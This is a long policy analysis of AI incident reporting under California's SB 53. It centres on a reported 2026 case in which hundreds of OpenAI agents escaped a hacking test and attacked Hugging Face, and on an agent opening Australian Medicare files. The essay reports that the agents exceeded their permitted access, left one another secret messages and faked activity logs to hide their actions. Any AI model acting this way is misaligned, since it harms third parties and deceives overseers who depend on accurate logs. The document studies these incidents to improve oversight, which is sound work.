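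Accounts of the attack's length still differ. California's legal complaint puts it at about two and a half days (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*). METR found that it lasted six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). These figures may measure different stages of one event. Developers should state in an incident report what they count as the start and end of the attack, because officials could otherwise mistake one attack for several.

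The estimated size of the attack also changed, from one or two agents at first to METR's later count of about 700. OpenAI also added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and said that incidents involving AISI and the testing company Irregular were separate. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes don't mean the public reporting failed, but that changing the claims silently would be a failure. OpenAI (2026) handled this reasonably well by putting dated updates for 29 July and 26 August above the original statement on its incident page.

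### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Three of the four categories are easy to rule out:

| Category | The Hugging Face attack | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering that injures someone | No known injury | No |
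| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known casualties, and damage far below $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that injures someone | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there was no known injury | No |
| Deception that undermines the developer's controls | Depends on three disputed conditions | Unclear |

The first condition in the deception category is that the model deceived its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the attack in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report has since given evidence that they did. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow spoke 16 days before that report came out, so he judged the case without some of the most relevant public evidence.

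Under the act, the deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so this condition is probably met. Arnold and Llerena also think it is arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

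The last condition, that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries quite remote from a disaster of the size the law describes. One could reasonably reply that the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without human oversight. These agents did both, and although they attacked a software company, similar agents might have attacked a hospital.

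The case for reporting is therefore stronger than it looked in July, though a court could still disagree. A developer in this position should file a report and explain that the incident may qualify. The initial report contains only four short items, so filing it is much less of a burden than a dispute over whether the company concealed something.

Cal OES told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible, but this incident was unusually serious. A law meant to warn officials about dangerous models should clearly cover an attack by hundreds of agents that their developer had failed to contain.

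### The Medicare files

News of the second case took much longer to reach the people affected. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
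| August | OpenAI learns of it | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government | 84 |

Without a death, an injury or catastrophic damage, this event could be reportable in California only if the agent deceived OpenAI, and opening the files doesn't by itself show that it did. Even if OpenAI had owed California a report, Australia might not have heard about it. The act lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or victims.

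Developers should warn victims separately from any official report. The first warning can be short. OpenAI could have told the Australian government which files the agent had opened, when, and whether it still had access, and sent the full explanation later. The government could have used those facts to check its own logs and decide whether to tell patients.

### When the clock starts

The table below shows when a first report would have been due under each of four deadlines, if that deadline had applied, counted from the event and from when OpenAI knew about it. The 48-hour deadline is California's new proposal.

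| Deadline | Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, from 20 July | Medicare, from 18 June | Medicare, from August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours, proposed in California | 13 July | 22 July | 20 June | 3 August to 2 September |
| 72 hours, New York | 14 July | 23 July | 21 June | 4 August to 3 September |
| 5 days, EU code for a cybersecurity breach | 16 July | 25 July | 23 June | 6 August to 5 September |
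| 15 days, California | 26 July | 4 August | 3 July | 16 August to 15 September |

OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face on 21 July met all four deadlines if they are counted from 20 July. A 48-hour rule would not have made OpenAI disclose the attack sooner. Most of the delay was the nine days it took OpenAI, after the attack began, to discover that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI learned of the Medicare event in August and gave notice on 10 September. That notice would have missed the three shorter deadlines whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the event, and it would have met the 15-day deadline only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August. Most of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI knew, so better monitoring would have helped Australia more than a shorter deadline.

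It makes sense to count the reporting deadline from discovery, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. But this gives more time to a company that rarely checks its logs. "Discovery" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the first alert, the point when staff understand what happened, or the point when lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition. Under the last meaning, a company could delay its report by prolonging the legal review.

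The time limit for reporting should start when staff have credible evidence of an event that may be reportable. For the Hugging Face attack, that would be 19 July at the latest, when OpenAI identified the attack on its own systems. A developer should also report the dates of the event, the first alert and the discovery. Officials could then see if a company reported within 48 hours of discovery but took two months to notice the problem.

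The irregular activity in May shows how much an early report might matter. Even if staff had first noticed it on 31 May, the last possible day, a 15-day rule for such warning signs would have required a report by 15 June, three days before the agent opened the Medicare files and 26 days before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could then have asked OpenAI whether its test environment was secure, although the activity may have looked minor at the time and they might not have known what to do about it.

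Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July raises the same issue. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company said the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so the earliest was at least about three months old. If Anthropic found it only when it searched its records after the Hugging Face attack, it reported promptly after discovery, but the victims still went months without a warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time, and that California's law covered none of these events.

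### A first notice and its amendment

A developer can meet a short deadline if it keeps the first notice brief and corrects it later. OpenAI could have sent California a notice like the one in the first column below on 21 July, and a correction like the one in the second column on 26 August.

| Item | First notice, 21 July | Amendment, 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Mid-July. We discovered our models' role on 20 July. | The attack took place on 11 to 13 July. We had detected irregular activity in May. |
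| Why it may qualify | Our models got past our controls. We don't yet know whether they deceived us. | The agents faked parts of their activity logs, which supports a finding of deception. |
| Description | Models in an internal hacking test broke into Hugging Face. | About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. |
| Internal use | Yes. One model is unreleased. | No change. |
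| Others affected | Under investigation. | The agents also made limited use of four accounts on outside services. |
| Action taken | We are cancelling stolen credentials and working with Hugging Face. | Our technical report describes the planned changes to security and monitoring. |

California requires the first four items. The last two add only a few lines, and officials need them to decide whether to warn anyone else. The amendment keeps the earlier answers, so a reader can see what OpenAI knew at each date.

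Published findings should also state the investigation's scope. When METR and Redwood analysed how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI limited them to certain dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives these as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives them as 26 June to 13 July. The outside researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their analysis therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did but little about whether OpenAI should have acted on the signs it saw in May.

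### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's consumer protection law, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Those claims don't depend on whether the attack was a critical safety incident. The state wants a court to order safer testing and a payment from OpenAI.

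California's complaint against OpenAI says the company admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Officials can't tell from the number alone how serious the incidents were, because a loss of control could mean a brief, harmless connection to a website or an attack on a company. They would also need a definition of "loss of control", the date of each incident and a short account of any harm it caused.

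Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has shared information constructively with Bonta's office.

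Cal OES found that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, while Bonta's complaint cites it as a sign of possible cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and emergency services. Both can be legally correct, because the reporting duty and the nuisance claim have different tests. But if the attack was serious enough for the state to sue over, officials probably shouldn't have had to learn about it from a blog post.

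The lawsuit may also make companies more reluctant to share information voluntarily, because its evidence includes OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. A company that had kept quiet would have given the state less to use against it, and Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that do not. A legal duty to report would reduce this disadvantage, since every developer would have to report the same kinds of event. The safe harbours that Kolt and colleagues proposed would also help if they protected a company from penalties for the report itself but not for the conduct it describes.

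### The proposal for a 48-hour deadline

After the summer's incidents, Newsom asked state agencies how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and recommends both the 48-hour deadline and reporting more kinds of incident. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), developers would also need verified plans to contain their models and shut them down. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law, CalMatters reported.

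Widening the definition is more important than shortening the deadline. A shorter deadline alone would still have left the state without a clear right to a report on the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, while a wider definition alone would have got it both reports, though perhaps too late to help. A 48-hour deadline matters most when harm is still spreading, for example if an agent has stolen passwords that still work.

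OpenAI has moved towards the same view. It opposed California's stricter bill in 2024 but now wants the state to strengthen the law. In September it adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. But a voluntary policy lets the company decide what counts as an incident. Reuters also noted that AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

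### Should developers have to report near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow definitions and time for analysis, so that officials don't receive trivial or premature reports. A tight deadline could also take engineers away from containing the incident to write reports.

Whether the state would receive too many reports depends on what the law requires developers to report. If five large developers each reported 80 incidents a year, a figure from the lawsuit, the state would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. A small team could read that many short notices. But the volume would be unmanageable if developers had to report every time monitoring software flagged an agent. A company might run tens of thousands of tasks a month, and even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce hundreds of worthless reports.

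There is good evidence that early reports can be wrong. An official who relied on the first accounts of the Hugging Face attack would have planned for one or two agents when there were about 700. METR published its count 37 days after OpenAI realised what had happened, so even a 15-day deadline would have been too short for an accurate count. But waiting for one would have left officials without a report for over a month. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report after the company has dealt with the incident. This answers most of the objection to early reporting, if the law requires corrections and doesn't punish honest mistakes. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk already exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

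The stronger argument for wider reporting is that near misses provide information before anyone gets hurt. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law requires a report only after mass harm, officials will already know most of what it contains. They would require reports of weight theft and loss of control, even without harm, and of events that reveal security failures or unexpected capabilities in biology or hacking. They argue that because the reports are short, the law can cover more events and save its narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. The International Health Regulations similarly have countries report events that may become an emergency.

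They also want regulators to be able to revise the list. An agent's first escape from a test environment is important news, but the fiftieth escape by the same method may add little new information. Rulemaking power would let an agency drop events it understands well and add new ones without waiting for a new law.

On balance, the case for wider reporting is better, but near misses shouldn't all have the same deadline. A workable law could sort events by how urgently someone outside the company needs to act:

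| Event | Deadline | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger to life, whether or not anyone is hurt yet | 24 hours | A call to the emergency authorities, then a written notice |
| Stolen weights, entry into an outside system, or deception that defeats the developer's controls | 48 hours from credible evidence | A one-page notice to the state and a warning to each victim; a fuller report within 30 days |
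| A serious failure that stayed inside the company or caused no known harm | Every three months | Counts by type, with a short account of the worst cases |

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents would need a notice within 48 hours. Anthropic would include its missing biological filters in its quarterly report, because it found no harm. Developers already send California quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, so they could add failures like this one without creating a new document. If Anthropic had found that a contractor had obtained serious help with a weapon, it would have had to call within 24 hours because of the danger to life.

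The difficult cases are failures that look internal at first. OpenAI's irregular activity in May might have gone into a quarterly report due at the end of June. By then the agent had already opened the Medicare files, but the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened. To catch such cases sooner, the law could require developers to give notice within 48 hours whenever an agent gains internet access they meant to deny it, even if they have found no victim. This would produce some false alarms, but a developer that has just discovered an agent on the open internet usually can't know yet whether anyone has been harmed, and potential victims won't know to check their systems unless someone tells them.

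## What to publish, what to tell only authorities, and who checks

A detail that helps officials understand a dangerous capability may also help an attacker use it. Researchers call true information an information hazard if publishing it would help someone cause harm. If a detail would help an attacker more than it would help a defender or an overseer, the developer should put it in a confidential version of the report for the people who need it.

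A developer allowed to keep hazardous test results secret could also hide merely embarrassing ones by calling them hazardous. Someone outside the company therefore has to be able to check what it withholds.

### Which readers need which information

Kolt and colleagues would send details of a model's training and planned uses only to governments. They would send risk assessments, incident reports, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts. Their table doesn't list the public as a recipient.

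AI developers keep training details from each other mainly to protect commercial secrets. A developer that withholds information should say whether it is doing so for that reason or to prevent harm. A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. It could also send evidence of a dangerous capability to some government bodies and not others, since a cybersecurity agency seldom needs the details of a biological test.

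The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, does include the public. It sorts information from biological tests into three tiers:

| Tier | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Public | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as agencies, researchers and other developers | Full account of how an attack might work, detailed methods and analysis, techniques used to improve the model's performance |
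| Private | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

Developers can move many of these items to another tier if the results are more or less dangerous than expected. The Forum's general rule is to share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard.

That rule favours secrecy. For example, it would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks. The Forum's members are also the companies whose work the reports describe. Yet Hong and colleagues published the design of their laboratory trial, which let readers work out how little the trial had ruled out. Comparing companies can also expose excessive secrecy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each gave useful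 details the other two left out. If one developer has published a type of detail without apparent harm, a competitor needs a specific reason to withhold it.

### Sorting four items

The table below applies the test to four items that most risk reports contain.

| Item | The public | Other developers | Independent evaluators | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold finding | The finding, the threshold's wording and the main reasons | The same, plus what to look for in their own models | The full evidence | The full evidence and the route to harm |
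| Test score | The score, number of trials, comparison group and limitations | Results by type of task | Results for every task | Results for every task |
| Test protocol | The type of test and one harmless example | Enough to run a comparable test | The full protocol | The full protocol |
| Safeguard weakness | After the fix, what failed, for how long and for which users | A private warning if their models may share it | The method, so they can test the fix | The method, if officials need it to protect people |

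Developers should publish findings like OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber risk. When OpenAI announced this, criminals learned that the model was worth trying to misuse, which the Forum calls an attention hazard, but they didn't learn how to get past the safeguards. Hospitals and software companies learned that they should prepare. The main exception is a finding that would reveal a specific new biological threat. In that case, the developer can publish the level of risk without describing the threat.

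A total score is even less useful to an attacker. Knowing that a model completed 3 of 10 simulated network attacks doesn't help anyone carry one out, but officials and customers can use the figure to judge the danger. A full breakdown of the results could help an attacker decide where to use the model, if it showed that the model was excellent at one difficult step in making a weapon and poor at the rest.

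Test protocols can be hazardous because a realistic biology question may contain part of a real procedure. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, since later models may learn the answers in training. The Forum recommends publishing one example with dangerous details, such as the name of the virus, removed. Evaluators need to see the rest to judge whether the questions were too easy or too hard.

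The case for secrecy is strongest for a weakness in a safeguard. If a certain way of phrasing requests gets past a biology filter, any attacker who learns it can use it at once, and the public can't repair the filter. The Forum would let developers share the method more widely after they have fixed the problem, or after a set time such as 12 months. Sharing it after a set time is risky if the method still works, so the developer should treat the date as a deadline for the fix. After the fix, the developer has little reason to hide that the weakness existed. Anthropic's account of its missing contractor filters, for instance, gave attackers nothing they could still use.

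Developers also need to make sure that a short report doesn't reveal that a model is dangerous. The Forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, and that researchers may choose to publish much less when a model has crossed a threshold. Each choice is reasonable by itself. But if a company publishes 40 pages on every safe model and two on a dangerous one, attackers can tell which model to target, and the public gets the least information when the risk is highest. A developer can reduce this problem by using the same headings in every report and marking what it has removed.

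### Warning defenders first

Some information should become public only after defenders have used it. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after the maker has had time to fix it. A proposal from 2024 would extend this practice to dangerous AI capabilities. The developer or outside tester who finds one would send the evidence to a government coordinator, who would pass serious cases to the agencies and companies that can act on them.

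Suppose a developer discovers before release that its model can exploit an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals use. It tells the coordinator, who contacts the software's maker and the agencies responsible for health and cybersecurity. The maker writes a fix, the hospitals install it, and the developer then publishes its finding. In the meantime, the developer could use the model to search for similar flaws.

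The arrangement depends on a coordinator with enough staff to tell serious reports from trivial ones. The coordinator would also hold a collection of dangerous findings that spies and criminals would want to steal. The method works less well for biology, because a software update can't fix a vulnerability to a virus. A developer may have to keep the details of a biological capability confidential for years while telling the public roughly how serious the risk is.

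### Redactions under California's law

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish only where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law, according to AGORA's copy of the act. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

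A redaction note that says what was removed and why is more useful than one that says only "redacted for safety." For example, a developer could write, "We removed two paragraphs on how testers got past the biology filter, because others could copy the method." This reveals nothing useful to an attacker, and an official who doubts the explanation knows what to ask for.

The act doesn't require developers to get redactions approved in advance or to send officials the unredacted text, so a bad redaction could go unnoticed unless someone investigates. METR tried one way of checking redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR examined the scope of the five redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected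 any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published some information from one redacted passage with little downside. It concluded that publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

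The wrong label would matter more in a document that California requires. "Commercially sensitive" is not one of the act's five grounds for redaction, so a developer would have to show that the information was a trade secret or fitted another ground. METR needed access and time for its check, but a reviewer could do the same for any report and publish a short statement of the result. METR published such a statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It said that, except where noted, no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

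Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and employees' reports under the act are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed and the figures combined. Because there are so few large developers, readers may still guess which company had a well-known incident, while learning little about the others.

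### False and misleading statements

The act bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt only if they were also reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a developer reports that its biology filters cover all traffic, but the filters have been off for one group of users for months. Staff who believed the statement made it in good faith, but if they had never tested whether the filters were running, a court might find that they had no reasonable basis for it. An honest developer therefore benefits from keeping good records of how it checked each claim.

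A true statement can also mislead. For example, a developer might report that nobody got past its safeguards but leave out that the testers tried for only two hours. Adding the number of hours would probably make the statement acceptable.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of how courts will treat safety claims, although the state is relying on its older Unfair Competition Law. Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Four hundred such penalties would equal the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits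 from the alleged misconduct, which could be worth far more.

### Scoring what developers promise

Outsiders can check how much a developer promises in its published safety framework. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, did this for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each of the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each part first, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

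The median framework scored 18 per cent. Anthropic's came first with 34 and OpenAI's second with 33, while Cohere's came last with 8. A company that matched the best score achieved on every criterion would reach 54 per cent, the "peer ceiling". No single company comes close to it, because the companies are good at different things. If one company scored 80 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10 and 80, both would average 45, but a company that matched the better score on each would average 80.

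| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices such as internal audit from other industries without new science. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. Analysis has the lowest ceiling, and all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Copying competitors wouldn't solve this, because none has a good answer yet.

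These scores measure what companies wrote down. A developer could score well by describing a threshold clearly, even if it set the threshold far too high. A company may also break its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. The scores also involve judgement, so a one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but another group that looked at a wider range of evidence gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

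SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism themselves. The results are also becoming outdated, because they cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Comparing a release with the framework

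Outsiders can also compare what a company promised with what it did. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had classed the model as high risk but didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release, according to Fortune (2026).

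OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards apply only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods. It had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, the high cyber risk was enough to require the safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, whether they were required depends on the model's autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model that can take on long-running tasks involving research and complex execution. That is a good reason to ask OpenAI how it ruled out long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove that the model had it as the framework uses the term.

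The act's good-faith exception covers statements but doesn't excuse a company for failing to comply with its framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the ambiguous wording required. The Midas Project can't sue for the penalty itself.

The Midas Project made a similar complaint in September. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which requires the company to rate every new model from one to three on four risks, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the system cards for three releases, the latest being GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian news report. OpenAI said it complies with the law and had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected that the older framework does not assess loss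 of control separately.

OpenAI may have made the ratings without publishing them. But its transparency reports have to summarise the results of assessments under its framework, and a risk rating seems to be one. A developer with two frameworks should state which one it adopted to comply with the act. Each system card could then list the commitments that apply to the model and the page where the company shows it met each one, which would make most disputes like these easy to settle.

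### Checking the evidence

A report can match its framework perfectly and still rest on poor evidence. To detect this, a reviewer usually needs to see material the company hasn't published. METR had such access for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed in February that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

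The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 49 per cent would have ticked the same box, so even 16 identical answers couldn't show that the chance was very low.

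Five of the 16 participants had at first given other answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was 15 people who thought it unlikely that the model met the threshold and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

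METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated dangerous research. Readers need to know both parts of that verdict, because a company that wrote only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would hide that its own argument had failed. The review was about automated research, but a developer could make the same mistakes when asking biologists whether a model gives novices uplift. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its agreement doesn't extend to them.

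Outside review also depends on someone asking for it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

### When the developer chooses the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for access or income may hesitate to publish a damaging finding, and a developer that can pick its auditor can avoid the strictest ones. Illinois's yearly audits will have both weaknesses, because each developer hires its own auditor.

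A company can keep considerable control over a review even when the reviewer is willing to criticise it, as METR's reviews show. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the reviews or veto their publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review of automated research, and METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

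The two published reviews can't show how often companies would block an unfavourable one, because a blocked review would never appear. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that the work was under way, since people would have asked why if no review had followed. Any developer that keeps a veto should also let its reviewers say publicly that they are working on a review.

But cooperation has advantages. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report and revised it, which led METR to withdraw two significant criticisms and six minor ones. Anthropic might have given an auditor it regarded as an enemy only what the law required. The best arrangement would keep this access but take away the company's power over the result. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators approve the auditors. A regulator could also assign them, pay them from a fee on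 all large developers, and receive their findings directly.

California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would give a developer a defence in some injury lawsuits. Requiring designation would stop developers from using unqualified certifiers, but the legal defence would make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. AB 1405, also as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Officials could then identify auditors with bad records, but developers would still choose whom to hire.

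In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Evaluators who work alongside the staff could notice problems that never make it into a written report, such as a filter that isn't running. But they would get to know the people they are judging, and may come to share their assumptions. The pledges would be worth much more if the evaluators could contact officials without permission, publish their conclusions, and keep their positions after criticising the company.

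### Employees who speak up

Legislators removed third-party audits from SB 53 shortly before they passed it. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* concluded that catching a company breaking its safety promises would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. The Midas Project's complaints suggest that this was a little too pessimistic, because outsiders can find contradictions between public documents. But only an insider is likely to know that a company left a failed test out of its report.

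The act protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give each employee who uses it monthly updates. Every quarter, they must share the reports with directors and officers, except any whom the employee has accused.

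If an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection is strong, but it covers only a narrowly defined group of employees. An engineer on another team who noticed a disabled filter might not be covered and might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. A developer that wants to hear about problems early could write the same protection into its agreements with all staff and contractors, and allow them to speak to its auditors.

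## What pandemic-preparedness reporting teaches

Health officials have reported outbreaks and laboratory accidents for decades, and AI developers could avoid repeating some of their failures. Countries notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of dangerous outbreaks, much as developers report incidents. Experts score how well countries have prepared for a pandemic, much as SaferAI scored developers' frameworks. Laboratories report escapes of dangerous organisms, the closest biological parallel to an accidental release of an AI system.

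### When a country must report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries. A country must report any event that may be a public health emergency of international concern, WHO's formal term for a health crisis that endangers other countries and may need a joint response. According to WHO's *Reporting events*, the country should assess an event within 48 hours by answering four questions:

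1. Does it have a serious impact on public health?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, contains questions for countries to answer about a health event. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. The annex also lists four diseases that countries must always report: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS.

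A country can't wait until it knows the cause of an outbreak to report it. If a hospital admits twelve young adults with severe pneumonia that no test can explain, the impact is serious and the event is unusual. Those two criteria are enough to require a report, even with no sign that the illness has crossed a border.

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, amended the regulations in 2024, adding a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency. According to a letter from WHO, the changes took effect in September 2025 for most countries, and on 19 September 2026 for those not bound by an earlier set of amendments. Under the amended text, published by the Council of the European Union, a country has 48 hours to assess an event and then, as before, 24 hours to report it, or about three days in all. It must also report what it has done in response, which California doesn't require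 in a developer's first notice.

Each country has a national office that handles these reports. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the office gets approval from the health department and notifies WHO within 24 hours of confirming a case of a listed disease. If the office strongly suspects a case but has no laboratory confirmation, it may still discuss it with WHO. A developer could copy both steps by naming in advance the person who approves reports, and by calling officials while it is still checking the facts.

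### The four questions applied to AI incidents

The questions need only small changes to apply to AI. "Serious" can cover harm that an event could easily have caused. "Spread" can mean that the event reaches other organisations or could also happen to them. The equivalent of a travel ban is a company cutting off access to protect itself, for example by cancelling passwords.

| Event | Serious? | Unexpected? | Could spread? | Others may cut off access? | Report? |
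|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
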